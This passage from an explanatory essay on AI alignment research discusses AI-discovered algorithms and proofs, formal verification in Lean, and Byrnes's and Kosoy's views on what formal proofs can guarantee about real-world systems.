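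Secrecy may protect such an algorithm less than Mayer hopes. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had, without human input, found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, that was much faster than most computer scientists thought possible. OpenAI announced a similar result that month. So a team that kept its learning algorithm secret might gain only a short lead before someone else's AI found it.

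AI systems can also help with the theory. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had posed in 1991. A day later, the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Problems about limits on regret and the errors of natural latents also have exact definitions and statements to prove. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress at reproducing published research from its code and data. AI systems had about 20% success on one test of this in 2024 and nearly solved it fifteen months later.

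Byrnes doubts that anyone could prove much that matters, because the real world will not be part of the formal system used for the proof. For the solar-cell system, somebody would still have to write the formula for honesty. If proofs become easy to produce, more of the remaining work will be choosing definitions and assumptions. People can start on much of that now, as Byrnes recommends, but where a definition depends on what an agent is, they will also need the kind of theory that Kosoy is trying to build.
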